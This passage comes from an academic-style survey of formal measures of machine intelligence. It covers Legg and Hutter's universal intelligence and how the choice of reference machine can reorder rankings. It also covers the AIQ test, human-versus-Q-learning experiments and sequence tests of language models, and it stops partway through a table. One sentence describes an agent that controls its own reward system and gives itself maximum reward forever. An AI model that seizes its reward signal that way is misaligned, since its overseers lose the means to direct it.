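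A clear advantage of Turing's test is that people can carry it out. Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition and not a practical test, because no program can compute *K*. They defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it instead as a sequence that passes a certain list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather have a sound definition and look for better approximations to it. That is a good reason to keep the definition, but it doesn't give us a score for humans.

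### Replies to objections

Some critics told Legg and Hutter that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong. Others said it was obviously right but already known to everybody, since it was little more than reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter answer that they were the first to put the pieces together, and that they derived them step by step from what experts mean by intelligence.

A more specific objection is that the measure includes only computable environments, so it would leave out the real universe if the universe is not computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, and that even if one were found, a computable approximation would still be very accurate.

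The universe doesn't provide rewards either, let alone rewards with a fixed maximum. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that calculates the agent's reward from the state of the world. They keep this system outside the agent's control because a perfect agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Relying on rewards makes it harder to test people. A program built to maximise reward will try to increase whatever number the tester sends, but a person may not care about points, so a low score could reflect boredom.

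Block's objection that a huge table of prepared replies could pass for intelligent also applies to universal intelligence, since the table of AIXI's first million actions is such a machine. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works if it can solve a huge range of problems. They respond the same way to the philosopher John Searle's argument that a system could give the right answers without understanding them. Understanding counts toward the measure if it improves performance in some environment, and is otherwise irrelevant to their purpose. They treat consciousness the same way. A high score would therefore be evidence of what a system can do, but not of whether it is conscious.

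They also leave computational efficiency out of the measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The measure does reward learning from little experience, because slow learners miss rewards. But a machine that scored slightly higher than a human would rank above the human even if it needed a power station to run.

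Universal intelligence avoids the "no free lunch" theorems because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Those theorems show, roughly, that all methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, so if they applied, no agent could be generally better than another. Legg and Hutter allowed that some other theorem might limit how high computable agents can score, but they knew of none. They noted that if such a limit existed and people scored above it, something in human thought would have to be uncomputable. Checking that would again require a score for humans. Leike and Hutter later proved that there is no such limit below AIXI's score, at least with discounted rewards, but their proof doesn't rule out a limit for machines of practical size.

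## Does a universal intelligence ranking depend on arbitrary choices?

The length of an environment's shortest program depends on the reference machine, so someone has to choose that machine before scoring any agent. Similarly, a task that takes one line in a programming language with the right built-in command may take a page in another.

The choice of reference machine can change an environment's complexity by only a limited amount. One machine can run another's programs if an interpreter, a program that translates between them, comes first. If the interpreters in both directions are at most *c* bits long, no environment's complexity differs between the two machines by more than *c* bits. This is the invariance theorem, and *c* is the same for every environment. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that Legg and Hutter relied on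 this theorem when they said that one could simply pick a machine, though they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare.

Small changes in complexity matter for universal intelligence because it puts complexity in an exponent. Adding 100 bits hardly changes a string's complexity if it is already a million bits, but adding ten bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 1,024. If one environment becomes *c* bits more complex and another becomes *c* bits simpler, the ratio between their weights changes by a factor of 4^*c*, which is about a million for ten bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same factor for weights rescaled to add up to 1, and notes that such constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

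Changing the complexities of two environments by three bits each is enough to reorder the agents in the earlier example. Suppose a second reference machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments, so that the first now takes 5 bits and the third takes 2. The agents and their rewards stay the same.

| | First reference machine | Second reference machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.334 | 0.203 |
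| Agent A | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Agent B | 0.069 | 0.266 |
| Agent C | 0.328 | 0.350 |

Agent C, which was just behind the human, is now far ahead. The specialist B, which was last by a wide margin, also beats the human. A one-bit change on the first machine would have been enough to put C ahead of the human. If the third environment took 4 bits there instead of 5, C would lead by 0.356 to 0.344.

### A reference machine built around one environment

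Hibbard showed how to build a reference machine on which a single chosen environment determines nearly the whole score. Suppose the chosen environment is chess against a certain opponent. On Hibbard's machine, the one-digit program "1" produces this environment, so its complexity is 1 bit and its weight is one half. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest as the original machine would. Programs that start with one to ten zeros never finish. The machine can still produce every other environment, but each now takes eleven more bits, and their combined weight is less than a thousandth.

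On this machine, an agent's score is within a thousandth of half its chess result. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter placed near the bottom of their ranking, would rank near the top if it nearly always beat the opponent. The definition of universal intelligence does not rule out this machine.

In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure that allows one environment to carry almost all the weight, and they design that environment to give AIXI a score near zero. It never gives any reward to an agent whose first action is the one AIXI would choose, and it gives full reward forever to any agent that starts differently. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with AIXI's action, including AIXI itself, scores at most 0.001, and every other agent scores at least 0.999.

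They also prove the reverse, that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

### What a bad prior does to AIXI

AIXI also uses the weights as its prior, the probabilities it starts from. Leike and Hutter therefore asked what happens to AIXI if its reference machine is badly chosen.

The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction. A system that predicts a computable sequence of binary digits with such a prior makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the reference machine changes that limit only by a constant. The predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can correct its beliefs after a mistake. AIXI, by contrast, never learns what would have followed from the actions it didn't take.

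Leike and Hutter use this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any computable policy, however poor. The prior gives a weight of one half to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward from the first deviation onward. While AIXI follows the policy, this environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence counts against it. With the threshold in the construction set to 0.01, AIXI remains about 99% sure that deviating would end all future reward. It expects less than 0.01 reward from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

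In one of their examples, the prescribed behavior predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly. AIXI follows it and is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. (If AIXI cares only about the very next reward, the threat has no force and it predicts well.)

Another construction, the indifference prior, applies when an agent cares only about a fixed number of steps. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and 100 steps. Every program for this reference machine starts with 100 digits, and each digit determines whether left and right swap at that step. All combinations are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect what it should expect. Every agent therefore gets the same score on this machine, which is also the highest possible.

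Making AIXI explore more partly repairs it. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero in every environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But they doubt that this is a good standard. BayesExp has to try actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where no agent can earn any reward, because it then does as well as possible. Repairing the agent also doesn't fix the intelligence measure, which still needs weights.

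### Can one agent win everywhere?

Agent A ranks above the human under both reference machines because it does at least as well as the human in all three environments. A natural rule would be to accept only wins of this kind, since nobody would then have to agree on weights.

But Leike and Hutter's theorem, discussed earlier with the cautious definition of "more able", shows that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. In their terms, every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to be a merit at the time.

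The proof relies on what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments". Each one first repeats the observations that lead to the point where two agents choose differently, then rewards one agent's choice forever and gives no reward for the other's. A scores lower than the human in the human's buddy environment, however able it is elsewhere.

A buddy environment looks contrived, but it takes only a few lines of code if the two agents differ in their first action. It needs a long program if it has to reproduce a long history before giving a reward. Excluding environments that need unlimited memory doesn't rule out buddy environments, because they need only a finite number of states.

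Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that a suitable reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents that act differently at some point they can both reach. For example, an environment might favor the lower-ranked agent by 0.9 to 0.3. If the machine gives that environment half the weight and all others almost none, that agent scores at least 0.45 and the other scores barely more than 0.15.

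### Should simple environments count most?

Even if everyone used the same reference machine, the weights would still be open to dispute. In the three-environment example, the simplest environment carries over 60% of the total weight. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, though it welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments.

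Hibbard gives a reason to doubt that Occam's razor justifies giving shorter programs more weight in an intelligence test. The razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the programs in the test are the questions. Longer programs tend to be harder questions, and an examiner might want those to count for more.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that an examiner can't weight infinitely many environments equally, because an infinite number of equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Whatever the reference machine, a finite number of environments determines almost all of the score, and programs beyond some length must each have almost no weight.

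Hibbard also worries that if early rewards carry most of the value, a lucky first move in a very simple environment may add more to the score than good play in a hard one. In environments that take long enough to learn, even the best agent scores almost nothing, because the rewards have lost their value by the time it knows what to do. One could count only later rewards, but that would ignore how quickly the agent learns, which is part of intelligence. Schaul and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent first practises without a score and decides when scoring starts.

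Removing the bias altogether would be worse. Hibbard limits the environments to machines with a fixed number of states that never return to a state they have left, and weights them all equally. Every agent then gets the same score. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that differs only in giving 0, so experience doesn't help an agent predict what comes next. With rewards of 0 and 1, AIXI would score one half, and so would an agent that always repeats the same action. Hibbard adds that ruling out returns to earlier states is less artificial than it looks, since the physical universe never returns to exactly the same state. A useful measure has to favor environments in which the past helps to predict the future, so the dispute can only be about which of these environments to favor.

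### Punishments and negative scores

In Legg and Hutter's environments, rewards are never negative, so an agent gets some reward even by luck. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) also allows negative rewards. Every environment then has a counterpart that gives the same observations but reverses the sign of each reward.

They construct reference machines on which twins are always equally complex. Each program must start with the keyword POS or NEG, and NEG reverses the sign of every reward. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same in both twins, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its total score is exactly zero. If one agent seeks punishments as skilfully as another seeks rewards, its score is the negative of the other's.

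This limits the choice in useful ways. On Hibbard's chess machine, Deep Blue came close to the top. Adding Alexander and Hutter's keywords to that machine would give chess a twin in which winning is punished. Deep Blue would keep winning there, because it plays to win regardless of the rewards, so its score would fall to zero. A person who noticed the punishments would start losing on purpose and score higher than Deep Blue.

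But Alexander and Hutter prove that their method works on any reference machine, so it doesn't narrow the choice of machine. A program that played well for either sign of reward would still do very well on the altered chess machine. They regard this sensitivity to the choice of machine as a possible advantage, since someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can pick a machine on which chess is easy to program. That is reasonable if the person calls the result chess intelligence.

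Alexander and Hutter also leave open whether to rank agents by score or by the score's absolute value, and consider both equally valid. Someone who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false exam must know the answers, so an agent with a strongly negative score might also count as intelligent. An agent at −0.4 ranks below a human at 0.3 by score but above the human by absolute value.

Even subtracting a constant from every reward can change what an agent should do. An agent playing a slot machine that pays between 0 and 1 dollar has no reason to stop. If the machine pays between −1 and 0 dollars, the agent should stop at once, although the differences between payouts are the same.

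### Skill and the experience behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to scoring skill at all, because a system with unlimited practice or unlimited built-in knowledge can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while having little ability to cope with new ones. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill, allowing for how far the new tasks differ from what it already knows.

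Suppose two agents earn the same reward in a hundred games, but one has never seen any of them before and the other has practised each one ten million times. Universal intelligence gives them the same score. Fast learning during the test raises an agent's score, but the measure ignores any earlier practice. The table of AIXI's first million actions is the extreme case, since it never learns anything.

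In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) makes the same distinction between what a system can currently do and how fast it improves. He points out that IQ was originally mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. The score therefore measured how much a child had learnt for their age. Present skill roughly indicates how fast people learn because they start out fairly alike, but it may not indicate how fast computers learn at all.

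The objection is strong against calling the score intelligence, but much weaker against the claim that a system can do things people can't. If a program proves a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove, the amount of training the program needed doesn't make the proof less correct.

Scoring efficiency also requires deciding what counts as experience, including whether a person's experience includes school or the evolution of the brain. Chollet proposes comparing AI with people on the basis of similar prior knowledge. This makes the comparison fairer, but it ties the test to what humans happen to know.

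### Could everyone use the same reference machine?

The simplest reply is to pick a sensible reference machine and stick to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes one fixed machine throughout its theory of agents that learn alongside one another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could settle on a "Schelling point", an option that everyone picks because it stands out. They could still write programs in any language they liked, and add an interpreter to run them on the agreed machine.

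Agreeing on a reference machine would make published scores comparable. But the choice of machine may change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller. The choice would therefore need a justification beyond agreement.

The obvious way to choose a machine is by simplicity. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Legg and Hutter suggested using the machine with the fewest states. This would exclude Hibbard's chess machine because it has to contain the rules of chess. The rule is definite, but counting states is only one way to measure a machine's simplicity.

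Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, in both directions. If chess takes 1,000 bits on the ordinary machine and 1 bit on Hibbard's, the ordinary machine needs an interpreter of at least 999 bits to run Hibbard's programs, so the requirement would exclude Hibbard's machine. It might not exclude a dogmatic machine whose prescribed behavior is to do nothing, because that behavior takes very few bits to describe. Someone would also still have to choose which machine counts as ordinary.

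In 2010, the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify a preferred machine without assuming a starting point. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to the next, with a move more likely when the interpreter it requires is short, and looked for where the process would settle. It never settles, so it yields no preferred machine.

Averaging over all the reference machines doesn't avoid an arbitrary choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that, for prediction, such averages produce the same class of priors as single machines do. Averaging requires choosing a weight for each machine, and suitable weights can reproduce any of the single-machine priors.

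*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter policy for a theory built on similar probabilities: accept only predictions that hold for every reference machine. This policy works for theorems about long strings, but it would rule out every ranking of agents, because for each ranking, some reference machine reverses it.

A more modest policy is to pick several machines in advance and check how far their rankings agree. There are six ways to assign complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits to the three environments in the example. Agent A beats the human under all six, agent C under five and agent B under two. The case for ranking A above the human is therefore good, the case for B is weak, and the case for C is better than its narrow loss on the first machine suggested.

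Agreement of this kind is evidence, though not proof. If one agent's weighted leads over another add up to 100 times its weighted deficits, their order stays the same on every machine within 3 bits of the first, because that ratio can change by a factor of at most 4³, or 64. At 4 bits the factor is 256, so the order isn't guaranteed. Interpreters for real programming languages are far longer than 4 bits. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the machines are similar, and languages that people have designed all tend to make the same things easy, such as arithmetic and lists.

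### Restricting the environments

Another approach is to stop trying to measure performance in every possible environment. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to a stated distribution over goals and environments. He wanted a definition that reflects how people and working AI systems combine some generality with a good deal of specialisation. The choice of distribution is still arbitrary, but it can be discussed, since people have views on whether driving should count for more than chess, whereas hardly anyone has a view on which instructions an abstract computer should have.

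Goertzel's second definition, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also takes computing resources into account. Schaul and colleagues call weighting performance by the resources used "seriously flawed", because an agent can exploit it by acting very fast and at random. If such an agent earned a hundredth of another's reward in a ten-thousandth of the time, its reward per second would be 100 times higher. Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same limited time.

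They restrict themselves to games because so many people already care about them. Hibbard proposes short programs in an ordinary programming language, with minimum and maximum lengths and numerical observations. The minimum length prevents a few trivial environments from dominating the score. Numerical observations let an agent learn from situations that are similar but not identical, as people do in the physical world.

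A restricted class can also make outright victories like A's possible again, but only if it leaves out the buddy environments. A collection of a hundred well-known games contains none that gives a huge reward for an arbitrary first move. The designers would have excluded such a game as bad, which is a judgment about what is worth testing. Wang thinks every selection of problems introduces some bias of this sort, and so recommends relying on many tests instead of looking for a single decisive one.

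### Which claims survive?

The claim that a system has higher universal intelligence than people is neither true nor false until someone names a reference machine. Naming one makes the claim definite, but a critic who prefers another machine can accept that claim and still deny that the system is above human level.

If a system does at least as well as the chosen people in every environment on a published list, and clearly better in some, it ranks above them for any positive weights on that list. Neither the reference machine nor the preference for simplicity can change this. But the ranking might not hold once other environments are included, because some reference machines would give those nearly all the weight.

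When a system wins in some listed environments and loses in others, as C does, the claim depends on the weights. The claim is still worth making if the system stays ahead under several sets of weights that people chose before seeing the results, and if the report includes the sets under which it falls behind.

Claims about a single task don't depend on how tasks are weighted. A chess program that beats every human player is above human level at chess whichever reference machine is chosen, even one on which chess takes a million bits to describe.

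## What happened when such measures were run on programs and people?

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because the weights depend on each environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate. Finding it would require checking whether any shorter program produces the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell them from programs that just take a long time (the halting problem). No general method can check that an environment's total reward stays within the formula's limit, either.

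Practical versions replace the infinite sum with a finite one. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, uses a fixed list of tasks and weights each one for difficulty. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original by drawing a random sample of environments.

### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness named their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It avoids calculating complexity by writing programs at random. If coin tosses choose each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a particular 11-bit program half as often. Short programs count for more because they turn up more often, so a plain average is enough:

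AIQ(π) = (1/*N*) Σ *V*(π, *pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of sampled programs and *V*(π, *pᵢ*) is the reward that agent π earned in one trial of program *pᵢ*. This saves a great deal of computing. An older test of sequence prediction, the C-test, did calculate complexities, and Legg and Veness note that this meant running over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

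Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight one-character commands, to which they added a ninth that writes a random symbol. The test works as follows:

1. Write commands at random until the symbol for the end of the program comes up.
2. Discard the program if it cannot read the agent's actions, cannot write any output, or needs more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle.
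3. Let the agent act in this environment for a fixed number of cycles, with rewards between −100 and +100.
4. Run the same program again with the sign of every reward reversed.
5. Repeat with many programs and average the rewards.

One of the shortest possible programs reads the agent's action, a number from 0 to 4, and outputs it as the reward. The agent has to learn to choose 4, or 0 in the run where the reward's sign is reversed. An agent that acts at random gets an average reward of zero over the two runs, so its AIQ is zero.

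Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, all programs. The simplest acted at random. Freq tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three agents used forms of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The sixth, MC-AIXI, is a rough, computable version of AIXI that learns a limited model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

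After 100,000 cycles per environment, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by the three Q-learning agents from most to least sophisticated, then Freq and the random agent. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness had expected the order from the long trials and treat the match as support for the test, though they concede that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. Even this kind of check would be hard for systems above human level, because people may not reliably know which system should score highest.

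The scores are estimates, since a different sample of programs would give slightly different results. Each test used 10,000 programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness reduced the error by giving competing agents the same programs and by sampling more heavily where scores varied most. Without the uneven sampling, almost 40% of the programs would have been at most ten symbols long. They found programs of fewer than five symbols dull, but could not understand many of around 30 symbols.

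No human took the test, and none could in this form. At four seconds per action, a single trial of 100,000 cycles would take 111 hours, and 10,000 such trials would take about 127 years without sleep. A person could manage a few short trials, but the sampling error would be very large.

### Repeating the AIQ test

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, reran the test with newly sampled programs. The best scores for Freq and the Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in trials of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in trials of 100,000. Vadinský could not tell which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI, which may explain the difference. The agents ranked in the same order by best score as in the original test.

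The agents' ranking changed when Vadinský varied the number of possible actions between 2 and 20. Most scores fell as the number of actions rose, and MC-AIXI's fell especially far. Legg and Veness had reported that such changes made no qualitative difference. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been tuned too closely to the five-action version. Either way, this is a small practical example of a ranking that depends on the reference machine's setup.

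Scores also depended heavily on the settings used for a single kind of agent. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI in the standard test. In trials of 100,000 cycles, one group of configurations averaged 27 points and another averaged 52. Configurations that looked only one step ahead averaged 40, while those that looked further averaged 49. A low AIQ may therefore mean only that nobody has found good settings. Searching for them takes a lot of computing, which limits how many agents anyone can test thoroughly.

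The differences between kinds of agent were smaller. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) considers the test reliable but suspects that its environments are not complex enough. A later experiment supports that suspicion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two methods that train neural networks. Both started with lower scores than ordinary Q-learning but reached a similar maximum score with enough training.

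The newer methods may be no better on tasks this small, or all these agents may be close to the highest achievable score. That score must be below 100, because some sampled programs give rewards at random, but nobody knows what it is. If good agents are already close to it, the test could not show how much better a far more able system was.

### A test that adapts to its subject

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already designed a test that people could take. They wanted it to work for any subject, biological or artificial, fast or slow, at any level "up to and beyond human intelligence". They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

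A short test can include only a few environments, so each has to be informative. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restrict the environments that Legg and Hutter allow.

An environment has to keep responding to what the subject does. If one wrong move ends all reward, or the reward never depends on the subject's actions, the examiner learns nothing by giving the subject more time.

Rewards also have to be balanced, so that random behavior earns zero on average in every environment. Otherwise, one environment might give 0.7 to anyone who sits still while another gives an expert no more than 0.2. If a test draws only a few environments like these, a subject's average may depend more on which ones it draws than on ability. With balanced rewards, a positive average is evidence that the subject has learned something.

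The examiner adapts the difficulty, giving a subject more complex environments when it does well and simpler ones when it does badly. Human examiners also use adaptive tests, and for the same reason, which is that tasks far too easy or far too hard for a subject reveal little about its ability. Adaptation also removes a fixed ceiling, because the examiner can keep making environments more complex as long as the subject succeeds. The test gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

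Speed matters because a program may act a million times while a person acts once. If all subjects get the same number of actions, a very slow one could take years to finish. If they all get the same time, a fast one has far more chances to learn by trial and error. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give four versions of their test, which differ in whether time is part of the measurement and whether the test can be stopped at any moment.

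Adapting the difficulty works only if complexity predicts how hard an environment is for the subject. Otherwise, moving the subject to a more complex environment may make the test easier. The first experiment with people provided some evidence on whether complexity predicts difficulty.

### People against a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a Q-learning program the same test. It was a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test that kept rewards balanced but used a fixed set of difficulties and did not take speed into account.

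Each environment is a small network of cells connected at random. Two figures called Good and Evil move through it, each repeating a randomly chosen sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, with every reward between −1 and 1. The subject can see all the cells but isn't told which figure is which. The subject can do well by finding out which one is Good, learning its route and following it.

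The people were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each played seven environments, from one with 3 cells and 20 steps to one with 9 cells and 80 steps. The researchers expected people to need about four seconds per action, so all 350 steps would take a little over 20 minutes. The researchers also ran Q-learning on the same 20 tests.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .506), but the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead, so people may have been slightly better or clearly worse. Both did better than random behavior, which would average zero. The researchers don't report what a perfect player would earn, so it is unclear how far either score was from the maximum.

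The number of cells made no significant difference to either average. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues therefore estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil repeat and measuring the compressed length. The table gives the correlation between this estimate and reward. A negative figure means subjects earned less in more complex environments.

| Cells | Steps | People | Q-learning |
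|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −0.47 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 30 | −0.13 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| 7 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| 9 | 80 | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| All | 350 | −0.26 | −0.44 |

Each row except the last covers only 20 exercises per kind of subject, so those rows are imprecise. Overall, complexity accounts for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards but only 7% of the variation in people's, so this estimate of complexity would be a poor guide for choosing harder or easier tasks for people. The researchers suggest that the difference may be because people remember earlier exercises, while the program starts afresh each time.

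### Why did a simple program do as well as people?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. The program in their experiment had no knowledge of the world and barely planned ahead, since it weighted a reward two steps away at about 12% of its value. They conclude that the test does not reflect the real difference between people and Q-learning.

Some features of the experiment helped the program. Before the test, the researchers tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar environments, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, for a total of four billion steps of trial and error. People had only the instructions. Chollet's objection that skill may come from experience applies even though the program's table started empty, because the experience went into choosing its settings.

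The interface may also have favored one side. The researchers used colored squares and neutral symbols, so that a skull, for example, would not tell people which figure was Evil. They showed rewards as green and red arrows so that people would not have to work out what numbers meant. But neutral symbols stop people from using knowledge they would normally use in a new situation, while a picture lets them use their eyesight. No unbiased interface exists for comparison, so nobody can say how much these choices changed the scores.

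Longer trials might not help people, because Q-learning improves with many repetitions and people found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. The researchers think the more basic problem is the choice of environments. Favoring simple programs produces many trivial patterns, and even the complex environments give people little chance to use their strengths, such as building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others who react to them (Good and Evil never react to the subject).

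Legg and Veness similarly suspect that the environments have a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. The moves of Good and Evil are random until they repeat, so there is often no rule to discover, and the subject can only memorise them. Legg and Veness also object that these environments don't come from a general-purpose reference machine, so the result is weak evidence about universal intelligence. Their own environments do come from one, but they never tested people, so their results don't show whether people would do better there.

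The experiment still shows that, in these networks of cells, a well-tuned table did about as well as university staff. A program that averaged 0.4 would have beaten both, and it would have been reasonable to call it above human level at this game. That score would have been poor evidence of any broader ability, because the table, which could do nothing else, had already reached the human average.

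### Trials with language models

*AutoEnv* (2025) keeps the rewards but replaces the random programs with small tasks that a language model creates from themes. It scored seven language models on 36 of these environments. Generating usable environments was harder than sampling BF programs. Only 60% of the themes written entirely by a language model produced environments that passed every check, compared with 80% of the themes that people had reviewed.

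Models scored higher in environments whose labels reversed the usual meanings of things than in environments with ordinary labels. But reversing the labels of an ordinary environment, without changing its rules, made it harder. The reversed environments in the sample probably happened to be simpler in other ways. An average over 36 environments can therefore depend on accidental differences in difficulty, which is the problem that a measure of complexity is meant to solve.

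Two other tests keep the measure of complexity but drop rewards and actions. In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues asked models to continue or explain sequences of increasing complexity. They estimated complexity from the output of a very large number of small programs. Three of the models were built to predict data over time. On binary sequences with a hidden rule, the best of these got the next digit right 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. When general language models were asked for a formula or program that produced a sequence, they increasingly just wrote out the sequence itself as complexity rose. Those models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by current standards.

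Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tasks, although people could in principle work through them. If people don't do well, beating them might show only a narrow skill, as with next-token prediction.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) also uses sequences, but replaces the abstract reference machine with a language model, so a "program" is a description in ordinary words. One example is the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, which gives the first letter of each chemical element's symbol. An item's difficulty in bits combines the improbability the model assigns to the best hint, given the terms shown, with the logarithm of the number of tokens it needs to work out the answer. If the hint has a probability of one in a thousand and the work takes a thousand tokens, the difficulty is about 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles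 the expected search.

The examiner starts with the rule and produces the sequence from it, so it knows the answer without having to find the rule. A weak model can therefore set questions for a strong one. The test also excludes sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with *c* if each letter appears one more time than the last, or with *d* if every letter after the first appears twice.

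From 151 candidate items, Hernández-Orallo certified 51 using Qwen3-14B, a small model, as the reference machine. He gave them to twelve language models, which had to produce the next five terms exactly. Difficulty predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, had an estimated success rate of over two thirds on items of up to 129 bits and under one third above 190 bits. The hardest item was 380 bits, so the test could also measure stronger models, although it has few items hard enough to do so.

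Hernández-Orallo repeated the procedure with two other reference machines. His figures imply the following difficulties, in bits, at which four of the models would succeed half the time:

| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 239 | 160 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 221 | 151 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 125 | 77 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 121 | 87 | 78 |

Haiku is ahead of Flash-Lite on one reference machine and behind it on the other two. Each machine certified only 32 to 51 items, so some of this may be chance. The two highest figures for Qwen3-8B are extrapolations, since its hardest item was at 190 bits. But the large gap between the top two models and the bottom two appears on all three machines.

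A model that gives a wrong answer on a very hard item may still have found a good rule. A language model also searched for rival rules, and it may have missed one that a stronger model would find. This is most likely on the hardest items, which matter most for measuring systems above human level. The test also leaves out exploration, because a subject that only continues sequences never has to choose actions to learn. Legg and Veness made this objection to the original C-test. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step.

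All twelve subjects were language models, so we don't yet know where people fall on the test's scale. Finding out would take far less time than giving people the AIQ test. At five minutes an item, a person could attempt all 51 items in a little over four hours. The experimenters would still have to decide whether to let people look up facts that a language model has already learned, such as the order of the chemical elements.

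## Which tests in use today can rank a system above humans?

When researchers call a system superhuman, they usually rely on a test that is much narrower and easier to run than a test of universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2020) argues in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that the idea of superhuman performance shares a weakness with Turing's test, because both measure systems against people.

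One of his examples is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that programs sort into ten categories. Programs have outscored the average person on it, but people wrote the labels that count as correct. A program can therefore beat the average person only on photographs where that person disagrees with the labels. A program that scores 100% has matched every label, and the test can't show whether it can recognize anything the labellers missed.

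Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four things that can happen to a test when a system passes human level:

| Category | Above human level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The score has nowhere to go, because people define the right answer or the test measures humanness | The Turing test |
| Projectional | The score keeps rising, but its size means little | Points in Pac-Man |
| Transitional | Testers make harder versions of the old items | Photographs with added blur |
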